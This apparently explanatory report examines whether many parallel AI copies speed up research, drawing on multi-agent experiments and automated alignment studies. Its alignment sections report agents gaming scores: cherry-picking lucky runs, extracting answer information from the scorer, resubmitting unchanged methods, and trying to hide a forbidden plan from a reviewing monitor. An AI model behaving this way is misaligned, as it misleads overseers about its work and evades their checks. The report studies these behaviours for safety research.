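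Prompts may do more for ideas than for votes. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Copies can also start from different papers, use different tools or run different experiments, so that each builds up its own record of the work. In *IdeaTaste*, agents with an assigned direction often cited a wider range of papers than human researchers did, but their ideas were still less varied. (A later section covers an experiment that assigned directions to copies working on an alignment problem.)

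Further training could make copies differ more deeply because it changes their parameters. Trammell argues that AI teams should eventually become more varied than human teams of the same size, since developers can reshape a neural network much more easily than a human brain. They could fine-tune copies in different ways or let each keep learning from its own work. Trammell agrees that today's copies are much less varied than people and calls this "a severe limitation". For example, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

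This is a prediction about what developers could do, and the trend so far may be in the other direction, since more capable models make more similar mistakes. Companies also have commercial reasons to train for accuracy, which pushes models towards the same answers. Variety would make safety harder to check, too. If a developer trained 1,000 different versions of a model, evidence that one version was not scheming would be weaker evidence about the other 999, so the developer would have to check more systems before trusting any of them with alignment research.

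## What does it cost to coordinate many copies?

Copies working on one project have to divide the work, tell one another what they have found, and combine their results. This uses time and tokens that could have gone into the research. Human teams have the same problem, and the best-known account of it is by Fred Brooks, who ran the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s.

Brooks's law, from his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, and the people who train them have to stop their own work. Someone must divide the tasks again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Brooks admitted that the law was an oversimplification. It also applies only to people who join late, so a team that is large from the start avoids some of this extra work.

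### Links between workers

The cost of keeping colleagues informed can grow much faster than the team. If any two of n workers may need to talk, the number of possible links is:

links = n(n − 1) / 2

Ten workers have 45 possible links, a thousand have 499,500, and a million have about 500 billion. Most pairs never need to talk, so the formula gives an upper limit. But suppose that every worker does have to keep up with every other, and that each colleague takes up 1% of a worker's time, or about 24 minutes a week. The team's output, measured in full-time workers, is then:

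output = n × (1 − 0.01 × (n − 1))

Ten people do the work of 9.1, and 50 people do the work of 25.5. After that, the total falls. Eighty people do the work of about 17, and 101 people get no work done because they spend all their time talking to each other.

Organizations avoid this by using a hierarchy, in which people communicate mainly with their own manager and the people they manage. A thousand workers in teams of ten need 100 team leaders, ten managers and one director. That makes 1,111 people with only 1,110 links between them.

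The hierarchy costs 111 salaries, and it also loses information. A message between workers in distant parts of the organization passes through five other people. If each of them passes on 90% of what matters, 59% arrives. With a million workers in the same kind of structure, the message passes through 11 people and 31% arrives. Two workers may spend months on the same problem because no manager who knows about both has noticed the overlap. Decisions that only the director can make have to wait until the director gets to them.

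### Why copies might coordinate more cheaply

AI copies avoid some of the costs that Brooks described. A new copy already knows everything the model learned in training, including programming languages and published research. If one copy has spent a day reading a project's code, a developer can start 100 more from the record of that session, and each begins with what the first one read. Copies can also use one another's notes and code as soon as these are written. Because of these advantages, Trammell expects that automation could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together.

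A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. On a long project, a developer therefore has to keep starting new sessions, and in each one the model has to find out what was done in the earlier ones. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes one such project. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions.

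Each agent started every session with no memory of the project and spent significant time working out where things stood. If the agents ran around the clock, an average session lasted less than three hours, so each agent had to do this about nine times a day. A human programmer does it once, when joining the project. Carlini shortened the process by having the agents keep detailed notes on their progress.

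Notes and messages lose information too. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call this a "coordination tax". A single agent has its whole record available, while agents in a team must compress what they know into messages. An average session in Carlini's project produced about 70,000 tokens. A 2,000-token report would leave out 97% of that text, though much of it would not matter to anyone else.

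Short reports allow a flatter hierarchy. A coordinating copy that can read a million tokens at once could take in 500 reports of 2,000 tokens each, so a million copies would need three levels of coordinators. A million people would need six levels of managers if each manager oversaw ten people. But 500 reports would fill the coordinator's context window, leaving no room to check any of them against the original work.

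Errors can also spread through the reports. If one copy presents a guess as a finding, the copies that read it may build on it. They are less likely to notice the mistake than a reviewer that isn't a copy, because they share the first copy's blind spots.

Copies can also interfere with one another when they edit the same files. Carlini's agents claimed each task by creating a small text file with its name, which stopped two agents from choosing the same task. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and then merged its changes with the other agents' changes, which often caused conflicts that Claude could usually resolve. Agents also kept writing new versions of functions that already existed, so Carlini gave one agent the job of finding duplicates and combining them.

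### Experiments that vary the team

Kim and colleagues, mostly at Google, compared single agents with teams of up to four agents on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer.

They tested four kinds of team. In the first, the agents never communicated, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In the third, the agents discussed the task as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with discussion. The table gives average success rates for the first two kinds.

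| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team without communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

The large gain in financial analysis came from tasks that divided naturally into parts. One agent could study regulatory news, another a company's official filings, and a third its operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and explored each part less thoroughly.

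In the Minecraft tasks, where agents crafted objects and each step depended on the one before, all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though neither job took any effort. A third agent did the only necessary work, and the messages between agents used up steps that the team needed for the task.

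Adding agents lowered performance by 0.3% on average across all tasks and kinds of team. Kim and colleagues calculate that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance, and that teams with both a coordinator and discussion needed the most.

Some of the harm comes from the fixed budget. A company with spare chips could give every member of a team as many steps as the single agent had, and the team would probably lose much less on the Minecraft tasks, but it would use four times as much compute to do what one agent could do alone. The teams without communication also combined their answers in an unusually crude way, so their results may understate what independent copies can do when something selects the best answer.

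Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain and coordination takes just as much effort. If this is right, better models will make teams less useful for any given task, though companies will presumably move on to harder ones. But the 45% figure is only a rough guide. On office tasks, a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, yet agents that discussed the work as equals did slightly better. Single agents had almost the same success rate in financial analysis as in command-line work, but adding a coordinator greatly improved results in financial analysis and worsened them in command-line work. How well a task can be divided seems to matter more than how often a single agent succeeds.

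Kim and colleagues report that agents working without communication amplify errors 17.2-fold. This figure estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens the agents used. These teams failed only about 1.2 times as many tasks as single agents did (63% compared with 53%, on average). Adding a coordinator reduced the 17.2 to 4.4, but the measure did not predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

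Four agents is far fewer than the headline counts. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of up to 32. The teams used a Kimi K2 model to build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. As teams grew, tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while total tokens rose throughout.

Wu and colleagues treat eight agents as the most efficient team size, but tokens per agent is a strange measure of efficiency. If a fixed job divided perfectly among 32 agents, each would use a thirty-second of the tokens and the total would stay the same. In the experiment, even a team of two used more tokens in total than one agent. Total token use is the more useful measure. It began to grow faster than the team did after about eight agents, so doubling the team from eight to 16 more than doubled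 the tokens used. We can't tell from token counts alone whether the larger teams finished sooner or produced better software. If they did, a company in a hurry might accept the extra token use.

Wu and colleagues then tried an arrangement based on the "surgical team", in which specialists support one person who is responsible for the whole design. The computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed the idea, and Brooks described it in his book. In Wu and colleagues' version, a coordinating agent divided the task and passed results along, and specialist agents communicated directly only when their tasks required it. The team produced software about as good as that of existing agent systems and used a similar number of tokens, but it took longer, which is a serious disadvantage when the reason for using many copies is to finish sooner.

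### A search that divided cleanly

Some work needs hardly any coordination. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes a search for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software finds only the features someone has told it to look for. An expert reading the DNA can notice other oddities, but no group of experts can read a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters.

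*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which Anthropic's scientists gave Claude Mythos 5 a single research brief. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. After 21.5 hours, 949 sessions and 215.6 million tokens, the agents had collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

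One report concerned an enzyme from viruses that infect bacteria. An agent reading the raw DNA beside the gene noticed a long series of evenly spaced repeats. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before it filed the report.

This work is easy to divide because an agent can examine one enzyme without needing what another agent found next to a different one. An agent that follows a false lead wastes only its own session. One good find is also enough to make the search worthwhile, so the agents don't have to fit hundreds of results together.

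Multiplying 949 sessions by 21.5 hours gives about 20,400 agent-hours. A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so this is nearly ten human working years in less than a day. But the figure assumes that every session lasted the entire search, even though agents were opening new tasks along the way. It also assumes that an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a person's.

The token count suggests a much lower number. An average session used about 227,000 tokens, which a model writing 20 tokens a second could produce in a little over three hours. Other assumptions, including the rate from Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's digital workers, give different results again:

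| Assumption | Human working time |
|---|---|
| Every session ran for 21.5 hours, and an agent-hour equals a human hour | 9.8 years |
| Agents wrote 20 tokens a second without pausing, and an agent-hour equals a human hour | 1.4 years |
| One human workday takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, as Epoch AI estimated for software tasks | 27 to 270 workdays |

These are all estimates. Agents also wait for programs to finish, which takes time but no tokens, and Epoch's rate comes from a different model doing different work. Still, the last row is closest to Anthropic's comparison. The journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* that the company hopes such searches could reduce weeks or months of expert analysis to hours. That would be a large saving, but far less than ten years.

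These figures leave out the work people did. Anthropic's scientists chose the question, read the reports and did the laboratory experiments, which confirmed that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs. The scientists have not yet shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT, called the search an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery. Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes one widely shared post, which argued that finding a strange group of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

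People also disagree about how independently the agents worked. Anthropic wrote that its scientists gave "only high-level direction". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports the doubts of University of Copenhagen biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre. His team had found the same pattern and shared its unpublished research with Claude. Anthropic denied learning from those conversations. According to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

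Yoon and colleagues point to the session records, in which Claude spots the repeats while reading the DNA. The records are good evidence of who noticed the pattern during the search, but they do not establish how much the scientists' own knowledge shaped the brief. Choosing a good place to look could save thousands of agent-hours, and a count of sessions would omit the contribution of the people who chose it.

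### A compiler that stopped dividing

The work on Carlini's compiler project was easy to divide at first. The agents had a large set of test programs, and when many were failing, each agent could pick a different one to fix. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting it to compile a different small open-source program.

Progress stopped when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Compiling it was one enormous task, and a single bug could make it fail. Having 16 agents "didn't help", as Carlini wrote, because they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes.

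Carlini got the agents making progress again by changing the task. GCC, an established compiler, could already compile the kernel correctly. He used it for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and used Claude's compiler for the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve at least one of the files Claude's compiler had handled, and an agent could narrow it down by switching more of those files to GCC. Each agent now had a different set of files and found different bugs. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler had compiled both of two particular files, so the agents also had to test combinations.

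The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of code and could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000. Carlini estimated that doing the work himself would have cost many times more. But he didn't report a comparison with a single agent, so we can't tell how much time the other 15 saved.

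Dependencies between the parts also caused problems near the end, when new features and fixes frequently broke things that already worked. Carlini added automatic tests to block such changes, but he still could not get the agents to remove several of the compiler's limitations. The code it compiled ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. He thought the project had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do, so more copies would probably not have helped much.

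Compilers are also a favourable case for teamwork because programmers have known for decades how to divide one into parts. Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, that compares the result to "a competent textbook implementation". The agents did not have to invent the overall design as they built the pieces. Carlini could split up the kernel task only because GCC, an existing compiler, already did the new compiler's job correctly. Researchers working on an unsolved alignment problem have no finished solution to fill in for the rest of the problem while each copy works on its own part.

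## What happened when copies were set to work on alignment problems?

Some alignment problems are outcome-gradable, which means researchers can automatically score any proposed solution even if they haven't solved the problem themselves. Anthropic researchers published two studies of such problems in 2026, one in April and one in August. In each, copies of Claude worked on the same problem in parallel, proposing training methods, trying them on other models and reading one another's results.

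### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April study concerned weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model with feedback from a less capable one. Anthropic chose the problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. The weak model stands in for the people and the strong model for the smarter system.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The teacher judged a set of examples, getting some of them wrong, and the student trained on those judgments. Wen and colleagues measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

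PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is what the same student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%, a student that reaches 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

EleutherAI, a research group, points out that a student that imitated its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, would score 0. In some earlier experiments, the student's accuracy began to fall late in training as it learned the teacher's mistakes. A good method has to teach the student the task without also teaching it those mistakes.

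Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The copies worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including computing power for their experiments.

The agents finished sooner, but their 800 hours of work equal 100 eight-hour workdays, compared with 14 days of work by the two researchers. The researchers were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. We therefore can't use the two scores to calculate how many researchers one copy is worth.

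Many of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another reached 0.75 by checking each of the teacher's judgments against the way the student grouped similar examples and keeping the half that fitted best. Wen and colleagues called this second method "alien", though they could still follow how it worked.

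### Agents with and without assigned directions

Each agent had a private workspace and access to a forum for posting findings, a shared store of code and a server that scored its attempts. Each also had a different starting direction, such as using tools for looking inside the model or giving some training examples more weight than others. The directions were deliberately vague, and the agents decided everything else.

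For comparison, Wen and colleagues ran another team of nine agents without any directions. They had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families of methods and measured the variety with Shannon entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. The entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents work on the same family and about 3.2 bits if each works on a different one.

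Without directions, the agents quickly settled on a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The team with directions kept trying varied methods, improved faster and finished with a higher score. The undirected team still reached a PGR of a little under 0.7, almost three times the researchers' 0.23. The directions apparently added nearly 0.3 to the final PGR with no extra copies.

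That is a large effect, but Wen and colleagues compared only one team of each kind, so part of it could be luck. They also found that more detailed guidance did worse. In development runs, they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many of these again involved self-training, and others sounded good but failed. A fixed workflow also hurt results, because it pushed agents to run full experiments before checking the underlying assumptions with small tests.

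Giving every agent its own copy of all the group's findings worked better than having agents search a central database by keyword. An agent that browses the files can come across a useful result it would not have known to search for. Nine agents can share findings this way, but thousands would soon post more than any one of them could read.

### Transfer tests and gamed scores

Wen and colleagues took two methods from the chat task and applied them to judging maths answers and computer code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding, and the coding score was still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 in maths but made results worse in coding. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

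Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They identify it as a method that had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, so the trial is weak evidence about the one that reached 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* emphasizes the failure, and both it and Anthropic's summary report that the failed method was the agents' best. Wen and colleagues suspected that their way of getting the production model's own preferences was too simple, but they also warned that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

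Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. They found patterns in the data that gave the right answers without the teacher, kept the luckiest of many runs, or extracted information about the correct answers from the scoring system. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted these tactics. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict. Adding copies would make lucky runs a bigger problem, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be further above the method's true quality.

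### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen and colleagues applied a similar approach to ten alignment failures in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Before they started, four other agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of existing methods.

Each agent then repeated the same cycle. It read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper. A monitoring model checked the code, and the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it to a shared forum and leaderboard. Teams worked for up to 48 hours or until their scores stopped improving. They could not train the target model on answers written by Claude or any other stronger model.

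Chen and colleagues scored a method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score it closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks, which is lower when improvement is uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, while an ordinary average would give it 57%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall.

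| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Hours to beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0 |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 14.5 |
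| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | No human ideas |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | No human ideas |
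| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

These methods transferred better than those from April. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also did better in almost every test with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in a conversation and another rates the result.

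Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. When a team worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model 12% worse on the other.

More searching did not always make a model safer, either. Chen and colleagues used Petri to test methods for reducing deception. On its scale, where 10 is worst, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. The last two scores are within the margin of error of each other, so the agents' further searching may have raised only the benchmark score. However, the researchers tested only four methods for each of two failures, and on prompt injection the winner did slightly better than the middle method.

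Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but their check could miss a drop of around 11 points. All ten winning methods lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The paper originally described the methods as preserving general capability. Its retitled version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), more accurately describes them as "largely preserving" it.

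### The comparison with human researchers

The human ideas came from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. They had up to eight hours for each idea and proposed 30 in all, covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the agents' best results in several runs, but the 20% is the average of all six human proposals. The difference between the agents' best method and the best human proposal is much smaller. In the main run, the agents' best method closed 82% of the gap, which Anthropic describes as 20% better than the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed about 68%.

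The agents had a bigger lead on jailbreaks, where they closed 67% of the gap compared with 10% for the best human idea, and on sycophancy, where they closed 26% compared with 12%. But the human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, which also makes it look somewhat better than it is. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

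The best human idea and the best agent method for the deception problem were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as training examples. The agents' advantage may therefore have come mostly from testing and refining ideas, not from starting with better ones.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 30 teams of agents one human idea each as a starting point and let 30 other teams choose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores, so the human ideas were apparently no better as starting points than what the agents could find in the literature. Some of the human ideas did badly when nobody refined them.

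The agents were also cheap. A team of five took 6.4 hours on average, or 32 agent-hours, to beat the best human idea. Running the model cost about $4 per agent-hour, for a total of about $128, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. The $128 excludes the chips for training, the literature review, and the work people did to select and check the benchmarks.

### A weaker model training a stronger one

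Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker Claude model could improve the alignment of a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method.

In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It used only about 2,400 training examples.

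This is more encouraging than the half-point gain in April, but the comparison favours Sonnet 5 because the winning solution was the one that scored best on the same audit, while the released model's training had to cover much more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### How the agents' ideas converged

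The agents kept proposing the same kind of method, even though they had a forum for avoiding duplicate work. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used one published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% involved training the model to prefer better answers to worse ones.

Giving each agent a different idea did not keep a team's methods varied. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of team on jailbreaks, running each kind seven times. Some teams had no human idea, some had one idea shared by all five agents, and some had a different idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas began with more variety than those with a shared idea (1.9 bits compared with 1.5), but lost this advantage within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were down to about 0.4 bits. The teams without human ideas had the highest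 final scores, though the difference was within the margin of error.

The August result seems to contradict the April one, and it is better evidence because it includes seven runs of each kind. But April's agents had vague directions, while August's had complete proposals and explicit permission to abandon them. The tasks also differed, and one family of methods may be the best for jailbreaks. A direction given only at the start may also lose its influence as agents copy whatever is at the top of the leaderboard.

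*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one agent assigns work throughout a project, reading the evidence so far and giving each of the others a different experiment. Without these assignments, the agents repeatedly built the same feature, and average progress fell in every comparison. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that try to speed up programs for AI chips. Agents that shared findings and had specialized roles produced programs with 1% to 34% less delay than agents that only shared findings. Both results suggest that agents need distinct jobs for as long as they work together, though neither comes from alignment research.

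Convergence may not matter much if the agents settle on a good method. Across the ten failures, teams with more varied ideas did not score higher. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge rated surprising. The resulting method for power seeking did much better in the Petri audit than the winning method from the ordinary runs, but the one for sycophancy did worse.

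Sharing probably helped, even if it made the agents more alike. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap after 150 scored methods, down from 23.3%. But each version was run only once, and repeated runs of a single setup differed by more than that. In *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents worked on training a small language model without seeing one another's results. Those that made progress took separate paths, and their improvements were incompatible.

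### Cheating and outside criticism

Anthropic's monitors found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others made training data that imitated a benchmark, or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. One resubmitted method reached the top three on its leaderboard, but no winning method involved cheating.

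The true rate may be higher, because the monitors were Claude models too and could share the agents' blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most attempts, since Opus 4.8 tends to mention its cheating in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not do so.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites the April study as an example of an early stage of automation, in which agents try to improve a score but people choose the score and decide whether a higher one means a better-aligned model. Even apparently precise tasks involve many small judgments, such as how to set up a test or interpret a conversation. This criticism applies to both studies and would still apply if no agent ever cheated.

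All of this evidence on alignment comes from one company, Anthropic, testing its own models. Anthropic has published the code for both studies, but no outside group seems to have repeated either yet.

### Could thousands of copies turn months into hours?

Wen and colleagues wrote that running thousands of agents in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. This is easy to defend as a claim about working time, since a thousand agents running for two hours work 2,000 hours in total, about as many as a full-time employee works in a year.

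The same total hours may not produce the same progress when split among more agents. If the April agents' 800 hours were divided among 1,000 agents, each would have 48 minutes. A single training run in that experiment could take up to two hours, so an agent might not finish even one.

The minimum time needed to find the best method depends on how many runs had to be done in sequence. If it took ten runs, each designed from the result of the last, those runs would take up to 20 hours whether there were nine agents or 9,000. The original five days left room for about 60 two-hour runs in a row. Wen and colleagues do not report how many the best method needed. Extra agents could have made the work up to six times faster if it needed ten, but only 1.5 times faster if it needed 40.

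"Hours" is therefore possible in a favourable case, but expensive. At $22 an agent-hour, 1,000 agents working for 20 hours would cost $440,000, about 24 times as much as the original experiment. Many of the agents would probably repeat one another's work.

The August runs give some idea of where extra agents might help. On average, teams reached 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. A team tried roughly 160 methods in a run, so a quarter of a run is about 40 methods, or eight for each agent. Eight training runs in a row take about four hours. A larger team could have tried the 40 methods in fewer rounds, except where later methods built on earlier ones.

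Two longer runs suggest that adding working time eventually stops helping. Chen and colleagues had 12 agents work for seven days on ten failures at once, first on a model with 32 billion parameters and then on one with 72 billion. On the larger model, the combined score rose to 20 out of 100 after one day and 39 after three. The agents then worked for another 80 hours, or up to 960 agent-hours in total, and submitted 112 more versions without improving on that result. Some versions did score higher, but they refused too many harmless requests, so the agents may have reached a real conflict between safety and helpfulness that more copies would not remove.

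Neither study tested how much the number of agents matters. The teams had five, eight, nine or 12 agents, but they also worked on different problems with different models and budgets, so a forecaster cannot use the results to isolate the effect of team size or estimate the parallelization exponent λ.

Experiments on other tasks have varied the number of agents, with mixed results. *Agensh* (2026) reports a test in which agents had six hours to reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats.

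| Agents | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% |
| 128 | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | 55.1% |

Each doubling up to 128 agents added 2.4 percentage points on average, and each doubling after that added 1.4. Larger teams also reached a given score sooner on similar tasks. So more than 1,000 copies can work together productively, at least when reproducing an existing program, but most of the benefit came from the first 128.

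In *ENPIRE* (2026), agents developed training methods for robots, and each extra agent came with its own robot. Larger teams found a successful method much sooner. Robot trials are slow, and the extra robots let the agents run more trials at once. An alignment team could gain in the same way if every new copy came with its own chips for experiments.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compares four parallel agents with one on four tasks. The four agents did better on three of them, by 21% in one case, but gained nothing when the task was to improve the training of a small language model. That task is probably the closest of the four to Anthropic's experiments. Progress also slowed over time whether or not the agents could communicate.

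Even these results come from experiments that finish quickly. Chen and colleagues expect that some of the harder alignment failures will appear only when a model works on a task for days, and that researchers will need many such runs to observe them reliably. Copies could do those runs in parallel, but developing a method through ten successive rounds of three-day tests would still take a month.

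## Which alignment work can absorb many copies?

Anthropic's agents worked on problems that a program could score, unlike most alignment problems. Other alignment work could use thousands of copies only if researchers can split it into pieces that copies can do at the same time and can check the results without using up scarce human experts' time.

| Work | Can copies split it? | What checks the results? |
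|---|---|---|
| Tuning a training method against a benchmark | Yes, with a different method for each copy | A program |
| Searching a model for bad behaviour | Yes, with a different situation for each copy | AI judges and a few people, if a copy finds something |
| Designing the benchmark | Partly, since copies can write questions separately | Experiments catch some faults, but people decide whether the score measures the right thing |
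| Working out what would count as evidence that a much smarter system is safe | Partly, but someone has to fit the arguments together | Expert judgement |

### From tuning to safety arguments

Tuning a method against a benchmark requires very little human reading. In the August study, Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method in a short paper before training began, and did not let it change the text after seeing the score. They did this because the agents produced far more methods than people could inspect by rerunning them. If studying a method takes two hours, a person would need 320 hours to study all 160 from one team, but only two to study the winner.

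Searching a model for bad behaviour also splits well. When Anthropic introduced its auditing tool Petri, it tested 14 models with 111 starting instructions, which makes 1,554 conversations if each model received each instruction once. AI judges scored the conversations and passed the most worrying ones to people. Extra copies help in a way that researchers can calculate. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent conversations is:

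chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs with a small probability p in each conversation, it takes about 3/p conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A one-in-a-million failure therefore takes about 3 million conversations. If each copy holds 100 conversations a day, 1,000 copies need a month to hold that many, and 30,000 copies need a day.

A person can confirm a failure by reading the conversation where it occurs, but can't establish that a model has no failures this way. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a partial solution called an auditing game, in which one team gives a model a known fault and auditors try to find it. A human auditor who has learned the answer can't play the same game again, but a new copy of an AI auditor can, so researchers can measure how often the agents succeed. They still learn only about the kinds of fault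 that someone thought to plant. Models may also behave better when they notice a test, so Anthropic tried to make the conversations in *Petri 2.0* (2026) more realistic.

Designing a benchmark is harder to hand over to copies, because a mistake in it affects every method they tune against it. Experiments can reveal some mistakes, as when the prompt injection method did well on one benchmark and badly on two others. But they can miss a wrong assumption about what is being measured if several benchmarks share it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that this problem will grow once agents invent their own measures, since a flaw in a measure would then spread to all the research that relies on it.

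The hardest of the four is deciding what would count as evidence that a much smarter system is safe. Developers cannot safely test such a system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models trained to misbehave, and then judge how far the results apply to the smarter system.

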